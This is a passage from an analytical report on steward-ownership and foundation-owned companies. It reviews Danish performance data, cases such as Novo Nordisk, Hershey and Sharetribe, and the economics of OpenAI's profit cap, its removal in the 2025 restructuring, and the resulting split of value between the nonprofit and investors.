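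Business and the professions are divided. DIHK's *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a statement from the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, calls the project the wrong priority for growth. *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF* (2026), from the notaries' association Deutscher Notarverein, welcomes it. Family firms seem more interested than their lobbyists. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 417 medium-sized family businesses, where 72 per cent favoured having the option and 42 per cent could imagine using it themselves. Those answers didn't commit the firms to anything, and the survey came five years before the ministries proposed a ban on risk capital and a tax.

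### How hard each form is to undo

The legal forms below are ranked from hardest to easiest for the people in control to take the company's wealth for themselves. The ranking is based on who else would have to agree, with more weight given to outsiders than to colleagues. It is a judgement about the written rules, and in practice a well-run veto foundation may protect a company better than an inattentive public authority.

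| Rank | Form | Who would have to agree to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | German GmgV, 2024 draft (not law) | Parliament, by changing the statute | Untested audits; possible conflict with EU law on moving abroad |
| 2 | Single enterprise foundation (Carl Zeiss, Danish foundations) | The foundation's board and, for charter changes, a public authority | Supervisors may lack staff or expertise |
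| 3 | Dutch steward company, 2025 principles (not law) | The council of stewards and a court | One person may be both sole steward and sole director |
| 4 | Separate owners for votes and capital (Bosch) | The voting partners and the charity, which would risk its tax exemption | No public body supervises the voting partners |
| 5 | US perpetual purpose trust (Organically Grown, Patagonia) | Those whom the trust's terms empower, with an enforcer or court able to object; at Patagonia, also the non-profit | Founders often choose the people who supervise |
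| 6 | Veto share covering ownership (Ecosia, Sharetribe) | The stewards and the veto foundation | No regular check on hidden payments |
| 7 | Veto share covering only the mission (Tony's Chocolonely) | The shareholders alone, for a sale or a new structure | Profit rights stay unlimited |

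## How foundation-owned companies have fared over decades

A foundation has owned Carl Zeiss for more than a century, and Bosch has separated voting rights from ownership of its capital since 1964. But admirers of foundation ownership pick these examples because they lasted. Judging the structure fairly requires figures that also cover companies that failed or were sold, and most of those figures come from Denmark.

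Endurance can mean that a company stays in business as an independent firm, that its foundation keeps control, or that the company still serves its founder's purpose when something else would pay better. A company can endure in one of these ways without the others. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, once owned a drug business. As Thomsen recounts in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), the business merged with Glaxo, partly because people thought this was best for the business, and the trust now only funds research. The charitable purpose outlived both the company's independence and the trust's ownership of it. In Italy, foundations kept large stakes in the country's banks, but one of the best-known banks, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, ran into serious financial trouble.

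Researchers can count closures and changes of owner fairly easily. It is much harder to measure how well a company serves its purpose, and so far researchers have relied only on proxies such as sustainability scores.

### The Danish companies

Foundation ownership is common enough in Denmark for statistics to be useful. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 per cent of Danish employment but half of research and development and 70 per cent of stock market value.

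*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tracked 394 companies controlled by enterprise foundations from 2003 to 2012. It excluded financial firms, very small firms and foundations for which business was a sideline. It compared the rest with every other Danish limited company above the same minimum size, about 50,000 in any year. The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, against 38 in the comparison group, so the study also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms, defined as companies in which a family held at least 5 per cent.

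After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, they found the following differences. The odds in the table are converted from their regression results.

| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other firms | Large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds of closure or absorption by another firm | 36% lower | 58% lower | No reliable difference |
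| Managers leaving per year, after a profitable year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Long-termism index, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

Family firms are the toughest comparison because they also tend to have committed owners. Foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership and relied less on debt than family firms did, but they weren't reliably more likely to survive.

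Managers' job security depended on results. After a year of losses, managers of foundation-owned companies were no more secure than those at other firms, and foundation-owned companies lost managers faster than family firms did. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives, while a foundation's board does not. This partly answers the worry that nobody will remove a steward's favoured manager who has a mistaken strategy, but only for mistakes that show up in the accounts.

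The long-termism index mostly reflects financial caution. It combines nine accounting measures of investment, employment and financing, and the foundation-owned companies' lead over other large firms is tiny. Nearly all of that lead comes from financing, such as holding more cash and borrowing for longer. The regressions show no significant difference in how the companies treated employees. Foundation-owned companies scored lower on investment, although that measure is crude because it records only whether a company reported any research spending, not how much.

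Advocates most often quote the figures on survival. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that a foundation-owned company has a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. Impact Terms, a website on impact investing, repeats a claim that steward-owned companies are six times as likely to survive that long, but the published study's estimates imply three times.

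Even a ratio of three overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders typically transfer a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so one that fails at 12 is almost never counted as foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and look separately at companies that had reached 30. Of these, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes the early failures, but the survival curves don't adjust for company size, and large companies fail less often.

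The study also counts a merger as the end of a company, just like a bankruptcy. A foundation that refuses every merger offer will therefore score well even if its business is mediocre. This method is sensible for measuring independence but poorly suited to judging how well foundations run companies.

### Profits and growth

Thomsen reviewed the evidence and found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others, although economists have good reasons to expect them to do badly. Nobody at the top gets richer when the company cuts waste, no outsider can take it over, and a foundation that wants to keep control will hesitate to issue new shares.

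Results differ between large and small companies, which the averages don't show. A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found that the large ones earned a higher return on assets (profit relative to everything the company owns) than other large firms, while the small ones earned a lower return than other small firms. Thomsen suggests this is because large companies already rely on salaried managers, so an owner's profit motive matters less to them, and because they need less outside capital.

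Slow growth is the clearest weakness of foundation-owned companies. The Danish ones grew by 4.8 per cent a year over that period, against 6.7 per cent for other firms. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would be 76 per cent larger after twelve years, and another firm would be 118 per cent larger. Thomsen attributes some of the gap to foundations' reluctance to borrow for acquisitions or dilute their control.

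Results from other countries are mixed. In Sweden, 26 listed companies with large foundation owners invested about as profitably as companies with other dominant owners, and more profitably than those with scattered shareholders. Norwegian savings banks without owners earned more on their assets than commercial banks between 1985 and 2002, partly because they had been cautious before a banking crisis. German studies are less favorable. One found that foundation-owned companies had a significantly lower return on equity, perhaps because they employed more people and borrowed less. Another found that share prices rose when foundations announced that they were reducing their stakes, but did not fall significantly when foundations bought more.

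The most favourable financial results are recent. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies around the world with companies of similar size in the same industries, using a sample of 296 companies and data from 2001 to 2020. Return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher under foundation ownership, a large difference given that the control group averaged 10 per cent. Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly relative to their assets.

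The advantage was larger in the life sciences. Schröder and Thomsen explain this with an old argument about nonprofits, that buyers who can't easily judge quality may prefer a seller with less to gain from cheating them. Buyers of AI systems have a similar problem, so the argument might also apply to AI companies, though nobody has tested it.

Listing on a stock market may weaken the effect. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points higher than listed ones and invested considerably more. They suspect that outside shareholders push listed companies towards short-term earnings. However, an earlier comparison in Thomsen's review found that listed foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Sweden outperformed ordinary listed companies, while unlisted foundation-owned companies underperformed them. It remains unclear how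 listing affects a company controlled by a non-profit.

### Whether foundations deserve the credit

Founders seldom create a foundation to preserve a failing company, so the companies that foundations own were probably unusually good, or unusually patient, before the transfer. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that long-term thinking could be partly a cause of foundation ownership as well as a result. They also expect that forcing the structure on companies would cause problems, since it suits firms that can pay for much of their own expansion.

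Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can predict profits that far ahead. Unusually high profits normally fade within about five years, yet these companies showed no sustained decline. Companies whose foundations took over more than 45 years ago did better than those whose foundations took over more recently. In the more recent group, the advantage in return on assets was not statistically significant.

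This reply is weaker than it looks, because a sample that begins in 2001 leaves out any foundation that had already sold its company or whose company had gone bankrupt. Foundations that have owned their companies for decades are in the sample because things went well, so it would favour old foundations even if foundation ownership had no effect. Schröder and Thomsen ran several further tests for selection and still disclaim "a universal causal effect".

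Evidence from companies that change owner is more convincing. In a 2015 working paper described in Thomsen's review, Kuhn and Thomsen matched Danish firms that switched to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not. They found no statistically significant difference in performance after the switch. Few companies switch, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Still, it is probably the best evidence on causation, and it suggests that a founder can hand a company to a foundation without seriously harming it, but should not expect it to become more profitable.

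Denmark's supervisory authority can demand information from foundations, send in an outside auditor or lawyer and, in rare cases, replace a foundation's board, though it may not interfere in business decisions. So the Danish figures reflect active supervision and low corruption as well as foundation ownership. The record is worse where those conditions are missing. Local politicians dominated the boards of Italy's banking foundations, and the banks they owned had more bad loans and thinner capital. A foundation under management's influence controlled 63 per cent of the votes at Ahold, a Dutch retailer that had a major accounting scandal. American purpose trusts have no equivalent of the Danish authority.

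Foundations have also paid for much of this research. *The Governance of Foundation owned Firms* (2023), a paper on boards, lists the Carlsberg Foundation, the Lundbeck Foundation and several others that control companies among its project's funders. Schröder and Thomsen thank largely the same funders, and Thomsen also acknowledges a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations* has an endowed professorship named after Novo Nordisk. Bitten & Mads Clausen's Foundation (2026), which controls the engineering company Danfoss, is helping to fund a new project at the school on how foundation ownership "can be optimised".

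The researchers disclose this funding, and they have published unwelcome results, including the slow growth and the lack of any gain from switching. The greater risk is that the funding affects which questions they ask. Researchers studying what makes foundation-owned companies succeed are less likely to look for foundations that quietly abandoned their purpose. The less favorable German results came mostly from a different group of researchers, which may also be a sign of the funding's influence.

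### Sustainability scores as a stand-in for purpose

ESG scores, which rate companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, are the closest thing to a measure of purpose. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher than matched firms, kept up their ESG activities through the financial crisis and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the gap at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

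That is a sizeable gap, and the behaviour during the crisis is the most interesting part because good conduct was hardest to afford then. But ESG scores apply the same checklist to every company. A brewery whose foundation exists to support science can earn a high score by cutting emissions, regardless of how well the foundation supports science. The sample was also small. Slides published by ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, describe an early version of the study with 57 foundation-owned companies, in which the social score accounted for most of the effect.

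Schröder and Thomsen's financial study also found that foundation-owned companies more often publish a statement of purpose that goes beyond profit. A company gives up almost nothing by publishing a statement, so this is weak evidence about what these companies do when purpose and profit conflict.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the closest established parallel to a large AI company. It spends heavily on research, its shares trade publicly and a foundation controls it. *Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*, a business history paper, follows the company from the 1920s, when it began as rival research-based firms, to 1989, when those firms merged under the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

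In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation held about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital and about 77 per cent of its votes, through a holding company and a class of shares with extra votes. Outside investors therefore had a claim on most of the profits but could not outvote the foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. It held a 26 per cent stake at the restructuring and has the power to appoint the whole board.

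In mid-2024 Novo Nordisk was the most valuable company in Europe, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024). Then its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs, and cheap copies of Wegovy spread in the United States. By autumn 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half. The company replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts, more than a tenth of its workforce.

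In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. They had proposed adding some new members while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted a more thorough change and thought the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to lead the board.

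The episode shows that a foundation can be an active owner. This one used its votes to remake the board within weeks. But it acted because the company was losing to a competitor, and nobody had accused the old board of betraying the mission. The job cuts also fit badly with the reputation of foundation-owned companies as steady employers. Schröder and Thomsen found weak support for that reputation in data from the financial crisis.

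Sørensen's double role brought the foundation and the company closer together. That makes it easier to act quickly, but leaves fewer people who can tell the company's board it is wrong. Thomsen's review lists board independence among the things that make foundation-owned companies perform better.

The crisis at Novo Nordisk showed that competitive pressure affects stewards even when they own no shares themselves. It isn't evidence that the company gave up its purpose under that pressure. Selling more effective drugs to more patients serves both the purpose and the shareholders, so the foundation never had to choose between them.

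### Hershey's near-sale in 2002

Thomsen names the chocolate maker Hershey as the closest thing to a foundation-owned company in the United States. Its founder left control to a trust that benefits a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust held roughly three quarters of the votes with less than a third of the shares.

That July, news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer for Hershey. More than half of the trust's wealth was in the company's shares, and they wanted to spread the risk. Hershey's share price jumped by about a quarter. Workers and residents of the company's home town in Pennsylvania protested, and the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. The court temporarily blocked it in September. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had by then offered about $12.5 billion, but the trustees voted ten to seven to call the sale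 off.

The trustees' duty was to the school, which arguably needed a richer, safer endowment, and they were not trying to enrich themselves. An asset lock would not have prevented the sale, because the proceeds were going to a charity. Danish charters usually make owning the company the foundation's most important objective, so a Danish board would have found such a sale much harder to justify.

Hershey stayed independent because a public official intervened for his own political reasons. In Thomsen and colleagues' figures on ownership stability, this would appear as another year of steady control.

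### Sharetribe and small technology firms

The statistics come mostly from large, old manufacturers, so they offer little guidance to a young software company with venture investors. *Steward Ownership made us coherent* (Kazanjian, 2025), a master's thesis at Aalto University, reconstructs how one such company, the Finnish software firm Sharetribe, moved to steward-ownership. Sharetribe had taken money from investors who expected growth, and its founders worried about where that would lead.

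Kazanjian worked from legal documents, internal messages and interviews with six people who were there. Sharetribe discovered steward-ownership in the autumn of 2017 and discussed it with staff in December. It told its investors later that month and went ahead although not all of them fully supported it. The shareholders decided on 16 March 2018, and the company became steward-owned on 17 May after raising new money.

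The main obstacle was legal, since nobody in Finland had done this before. Joint decision-making helped, as did a good fit between the new rules and how the company already saw itself. In the thesis, Kazanjian concludes that the change protected the mission in law and gave the company access to impact investors, who accept limits on their returns in exchange for social benefit. Kazanjian also argues that changing governance rules can help transform an organisation, contrary to the view that values and ways of thinking have to change first.

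This is useful evidence that a venture-funded technology company can change course while it is still small. It is much weaker evidence that the change works, because Sharetribe was a partner in the research, the interviewees were recalling events from seven years earlier, and there was no similar company for comparison. The change also fit the company's existing identity, which raises the selection problem from the Danish studies on a smaller scale. Sharetribe also needed far less capital than a leading AI developer has to raise.

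### Promises to hold back a product

None of this research tests a promise to delay or withhold a profitable product because it might be dangerous. In most foundation-owned companies, commercial success also serves the founder's purpose. When Carlsberg sells more beer, its foundation has more to give to science. An AI company that takes its safety promises seriously may at some point have to sell less, or release a model later than its rivals, and a brewery's decades of good dividends are little evidence of whether the AI company's controllers would agree to that.

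The statistics on profit and survival would probably not show whether a company had broken a safety commitment. They average thousands of company-years, while a company can break a commitment with a single decision to skip a test before a launch. If it suffered no consequences, it would look more profitable and no less durable.

Most enterprise foundations exist, explicitly or implicitly, to preserve the company, which is a large part of why their companies last. That goal could become a problem at an AI developer. If the safest course were to stop building a system on which the company's survival depended, stewards with a duty to preserve the company would have a strong reason to keep building it.

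## Profit caps and the cap OpenAI removed

Foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their growth out of profits. A young company with heavy costs and no profits has to sell outsiders a claim on its future earnings, and if that claim has no limit, success may enrich investors far more than it serves the company's purpose. A profit cap sets a fixed limit on the total return an investor may receive, and any value beyond it goes to the company or its purpose. Under a cap of three times, someone who invests €100,000 can get back at most €300,000, including the original €100,000.

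OpenAI adopted a profit cap in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. Otherwise it is mostly small companies that use them.

### Caps, dividend limits and asset locks

A profit cap limits the total that investors can ever receive, unlike a limit on yearly dividends. In a community interest company, a British form for businesses that serve a community, private shareholders may together receive no more than 35 per cent of distributable profits as dividends, but the law does not limit what they may collect over the years.

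Suppose investors put £700,000 into a community interest company that then earns £1 million a year. It may pay them £350,000 a year, which returns their money after two years and ten times their money after twenty, and the payments can continue. A cap of three times their investment would end the payments after six years. But the dividend limit keeps at least £650,000 a year in the business from the start, while a cap alone would let the company pay out its entire profit until the investors reached the cap.

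An asset lock restricts who may take money out of a company, while a profit cap limits how much an investor may take. A company whose investors have both votes and a capped return lacks a full asset lock, because people in control can still profit up to the cap. A company can have a full asset lock and still pay investors without limit, as long as those investors have no votes.

### Capped shares in practice

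Steward-owned companies are hardest to finance in their early years, when income is low and risk is high, according to Triodos, a Dutch bank. The usual solution is to sell shares that carry both votes and dividends. Sumthing, a company that works to restore nature, instead sold non-voting shares in three investment rounds. It uses half of its profit to pay dividends until each holder reaches a cap, so investors' returns are limited each year as well as in total.

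Other companies use profit-participating loans, which they repay with an agreed share of profits for a set time or until the lender has received a set multiple of the loan. Sprinklr issued non-voting preferred shares that carry a fixed yearly dividend, with the option of paying the shares off. The Finnish firm Sharetribe plans to buy back its investors' shares at a price fixed in advance, which has the same effect as a cap. In each case the outsiders' claim can end without the company having to sell itself to pay them.

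### What a multiple is worth per year

Investors compare opportunities by yearly return, so a multiple means little to them unless they know when they will be paid. If an investor receives *c* times the original investment in one payment after *T* years, the yearly return is c^(1/T) − 1. Three times the investment after seven years is a return of about 17 per cent a year, and 100 times after ten years is about 58 per cent.

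| Cap | Reached in 5 years | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| 10 times | 58% | 39% | 26% | 12% |
| 100 times | 151% | 93% | 58% | 26% |

A company like Sumthing pays in instalments, which raises the investor's annual return under the same cap. Suppose an investor puts in €100,000 with a cap of three times that amount and reaches the cap in the tenth year. The return is 12 per cent a year if the company pays the full €300,000 at the end. It is 15 per cent if the company pays nothing for five years and then €60,000 a year for five years, and 27 per cent if it pays €30,000 a year for ten years.

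A cap removes an investor's interest in unlimited growth but leaves a strong interest in being paid quickly. The stewards still have to resist pressure for early payouts, which is one reason to combine a cap with a yearly limit on payouts.

### When a cap binds

A profit cap limits an investor's returns only if the company grows enough for those returns to reach the cap. Leaving aside later share issues, a cap of 100 times the investment is reached when the company is worth 100 times what it was worth at the time of the investment. That is $100 billion for money invested at a valuation of $1 billion, but it would be $15.7 trillion for money invested at $157 billion, OpenAI's valuation in October 2024. A company that wants its cap to keep mattering therefore has to offer later investors much lower multiples.

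*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes the *Observer*'s verdict that OpenAI's cap was "so high that it might as well not exist". That looked reasonable in 2019 but looks weaker now. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion when its first investors came in, the cap would have begun to limit their returns at a valuation of around $300 billion, or somewhat higher after dilution by new shares. OpenAI reached $300 billion in 2025. Even a very high cap takes away part of the return venture investors care about, because they make most of their money from a few enormous successes.

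### OpenAI's cap from 2019 to 2025

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new partnership, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and talent. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor. For the first round, whose backers included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times the investment, which OpenAI justified by the risk these backers were taking. Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* gives the example of an investor with $10 million, who could receive at most $1 billion.

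The investors had no guaranteed minimum return. They signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and it designed the cap for that outcome. But in the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it might change the structure "as the world changes".

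Microsoft invested a few months later. It was not part of the first round, and OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that later investors would have different caps.

The order of payment mattered as much as the multiples, but outsiders know it only roughly. According to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a brief note from the research firm Sacra, the earliest investors and employees came first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit received the surplus once the others had reached their caps. Feldman and colleagues, relying on press reports, say that Microsoft had a right to up to 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its investment. By either account, the nonprofit was among the last to be paid and, like shareholders in a heavily indebted company, might receive nothing.

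The multiples changed as OpenAI grew. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Sam Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. In 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 200 times within four years and 600 times within ten. An investor who had reached the cap would become entitled to more every year, so it would work more like a generous dividend limit than a profit cap.

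OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation kept control of the board but gave up its claim to the surplus above the caps.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

Let V be the total value the company can distribute, and C the sum of everyone's caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With a 26 per cent stake, it receives 0.26V. The cap is better for the nonprofit when V − C exceeds 0.26V, that is, when V exceeds C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C.

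The table uses an illustrative C of $300 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $405 billion.

| Value of the company (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% | Better for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | Stake |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion | Equal |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion | Cap |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Cap |

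Nobody knows V in advance, so the nonprofit was exchanging one uncertain payoff for another. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the company has a nine in ten chance of being worth $100 billion and a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion. On average, the cap would be worth $970 billion to the nonprofit and the stake $283 billion. But in the more likely case, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap, while its stake would be worth $26 billion.

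The real C is uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion. That would put the break-even point at $368 billion, well below the roughly $500 billion at which the restructuring valued the company. On these figures, the nonprofit exchanged a claim worth $228 billion for one worth $130 billion. The comparison is crude because a valuation is a forecast of profits that may never arrive. The reported yearly increases would also have raised C.

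### The warrant and later dilution

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to acquire more shares. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional stock, and the amount grows with the price. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17 per cent a year. Starting from $500 billion, that rise would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

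The warrant returns some of the upside to the Foundation in the best outcomes, where it gave up the most. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant". With the illustrative numbers above, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding to 97 per cent to match what it would have received under the old cap if OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, and shareholders would not have accepted that.

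Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report, based on a tax filing, that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are outside the 26 per cent and are presumably mainly the warrant, so the second figure gives a rough idea of the warrant's value.

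The Foundation's 26 per cent stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares and the Foundation doesn't buy any. Microsoft's stake was 27 per cent after the restructuring but would have been 32.5 per cent without the funding rounds that preceded it, OpenAI said in its announcement of the new partnership. According to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous website whose figures need caution, OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that bought new shares, they made up 14 per cent of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 per cent. The website still lists the stake at 25.8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the round. A stock market listing could dilute the stake again. By June 2026 OpenAI had confidentially filed for one but had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market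 debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

Dilution at a fair price leaves the value of the Foundation's stake unchanged on the day, because 22 per cent of $852 billion is worth as much as 26 per cent of the company before the new money came in. But it reduces the Foundation's share of any later change in the company's value.

Critics of the restructuring tend to leave out that new funding would also have weakened the nonprofit's old claim. Even if the caps stay the same, each new capped investment adds to the claims paid before the nonprofit's. Had OpenAI raised the same $122 billion under a cap of five times, it would have added $610 billion to C. Together with the earlier illustrative $300 billion, $910 billion would have been owed to others before the nonprofit received anything. At a valuation of $852 billion, the nonprofit would have been entitled to nothing,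 compared with about $190 billion under the diluted stake. The old claim would have been worth more than the stake only at valuations above roughly $1.2 trillion.

### Why OpenAI removed it

Investors wanted the cap gone and could make their funding depend on its removal. Feldman and colleagues cite a report that the October 2024 funding round obliged OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit business within two years, or the investment would turn into debt. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could similarly have cut its $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The $10 billion at risk was roughly forty times the €250 million that, by the Purpose Foundation's count, has gone into all steward-owned companies.

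The investors could not outvote the nonprofit, but they did not need to in order to get the cap removed, which supports Sanders and Neitzel's concession that investors can have power without votes. The cap was a contract between OpenAI and its investors, so they could agree to replace it, subject to oversight by the state attorneys general. The Purpose Foundation holds a veto share at Ecosia, but no independent foundation held one over OpenAI's cap. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of AI companies' structures, Lévesque (2026) also links the companies' convergence on commercial goals to their constant need to raise money.

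Investors might still have financed a capped OpenAI. SoftBank could have cut its contribution by a third but not withdrawn it, and earlier investors had put in billions for capped returns, though some probably expected the cap to be removed.

Simplicity was a more ordinary reason for removing the cap. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025), Levine describes the old arrangement as complicated, with employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft each entitled to different cash flows from future profits. To value one claim, a buyer had to know the size and order of all the others. Ordinary shares are much easier to price, give to employees and sell on a stock exchange. This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle how many shares the nonprofit should have received.

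From the nonprofit's point of view, the best argument for removing the cap is that it gets money sooner. Under the cap, it might have waited decades for any. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI is the artificial general intelligence that OpenAI wants to build. If spending on safety or on preparing society is most useful before AGI exists, $130 billion now may do more good than several times as much later.

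The Foundation has been slow to distribute its money so far. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of the $130 billion existed on paper and was not cash for grants. The tax filing shows about $41 million in grants for 2025, although the Foundation started that year with only $14 million on hand. It has since hired more staff, and at the time of the restructuring it announced a $25 billion commitment. Raising all of that by selling shares at the October 2025 valuation would require it to sell 5 percentage points of its 26% stake and give up any later gains on those shares.

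### The loss of the upside

Critics object mainly to what happens if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it originally described. Fortune (2025) reported that some argue profits meant for a charitable purpose will now go to venture investors, co-founders and employees. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential value to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Lovely wrote that under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than one per cent of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. With Levine's figure for C, the nonprofit's share would have been about $30.6 trillion, whereas a 26 per cent stake would give it $8 trillion before dilution and the warrant.

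The cap existed for the case of a company worth $30.9 trillion, though that sounds fanciful and one could fairly refuse to base a charity's finances on it. In a modest outcome the cap did little for the public, since investors would have taken most of the money anyway. It mattered only if AI made one company richer than any in history, in which case it would have sent nearly all of the excess to an organisation obliged to benefit humanity.

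Taylor, who argues about timing, and Lovely, who argues about scale, disagree more about what the world will be like after AGI than about finance. OpenAI once warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play then. If money hardly matters by then, the Foundation did well to get some early. If it still buys food, housing and political influence, and many people can no longer earn it by working, the surplus would be worth more to them than anything the Foundation can fund today. The second possibility seems at least as likely, and the exchange leaves the Foundation poorly prepared for it. A smaller stake now plus a claim on most of the value above, say, $5 trillion would have covered both possibilities. The warrant is probably a weak version of such a claim, given its 15-year wait and undisclosed size.

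## Leaders without a financial stake

A profit cap limits what investors can earn, but the people who run a company may have as much reason as any investor to put profit first. Under steward-ownership, they can draw a salary but cannot hold any equity, meaning shares, options or any other claim that gains value as profits or the company's sale price rise.

A salary still gives leaders some interest in profit. Sanders and Neitzel acknowledge in a footnote that stewards who work in the business need it to do well enough to keep their jobs. The rule is meant to ensure that once the company is financially secure, higher profits do not make its leaders richer.

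### How strict the rule can be

The German draft law caps pay at a market salary. That limit is easy to apply to a maker of window frames, because an auditor can look up what similar firms pay. Large technology companies pay their chief executives mostly in stock, which the draft forbids, so somebody would have to decide how much cash is equivalent. If that came to tens of millions of euros a year, the chief executive would have a financial reason to protect the job at the mission's expense.

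The Dutch principles avoid this problem by tying stewards' pay to the law that limits executive salaries in the public sector, where the general maximum was €246,000 in 2025. But the limit covers only the council of stewards, so a managing director, who may also hold profit-bearing shares, could earn more.

OpenAI's 2019 rules were fairly loose. A minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the for-profit company, but those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

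### The argument from incentives

The case for leaders without stakes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A financial stake in a company bends its leaders' judgement towards profit.
2. Leaders without a stake will decide according to the mission.
3. Therefore, leaders without a stake will protect the mission when it conflicts with profit.

Sanders and Neitzel explain the first premise through rewards and punishments. Shareholders reward managers with stock options and bonuses for raising profits, and dismiss them when profits disappoint. Directors' legal duties have little effect by comparison, because directors can defend almost any decision that helps staff or customers as good for profits in the long run. An asset lock forbids these rewards and makes dismissal for disappointing profits unlikely.

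This argument about incentives is plausible, but there is little data to support it. The Danish statistics cannot settle it because executives there may hold profit rights. Sanders and a colleague interviewed 25 founders and managers of steward-owned businesses in early 2023 and found that purpose was very important to them, but people who choose to run such a business would probably say so under any pay scheme.

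Critics in Germany point out that a company with an asset lock can still sell cigarettes or fossil fuels. Sanders and Neitzel agree that the mechanism is not automatic. They claim only that the lock removes incentives that work against leaders who already want to pursue a purpose. This claim is weaker than the second premise and easier to defend.

The conclusion also depends on leaders judging correctly what the mission requires and having enough power to carry out their decision. Advocates tend to leave both assumptions unstated.

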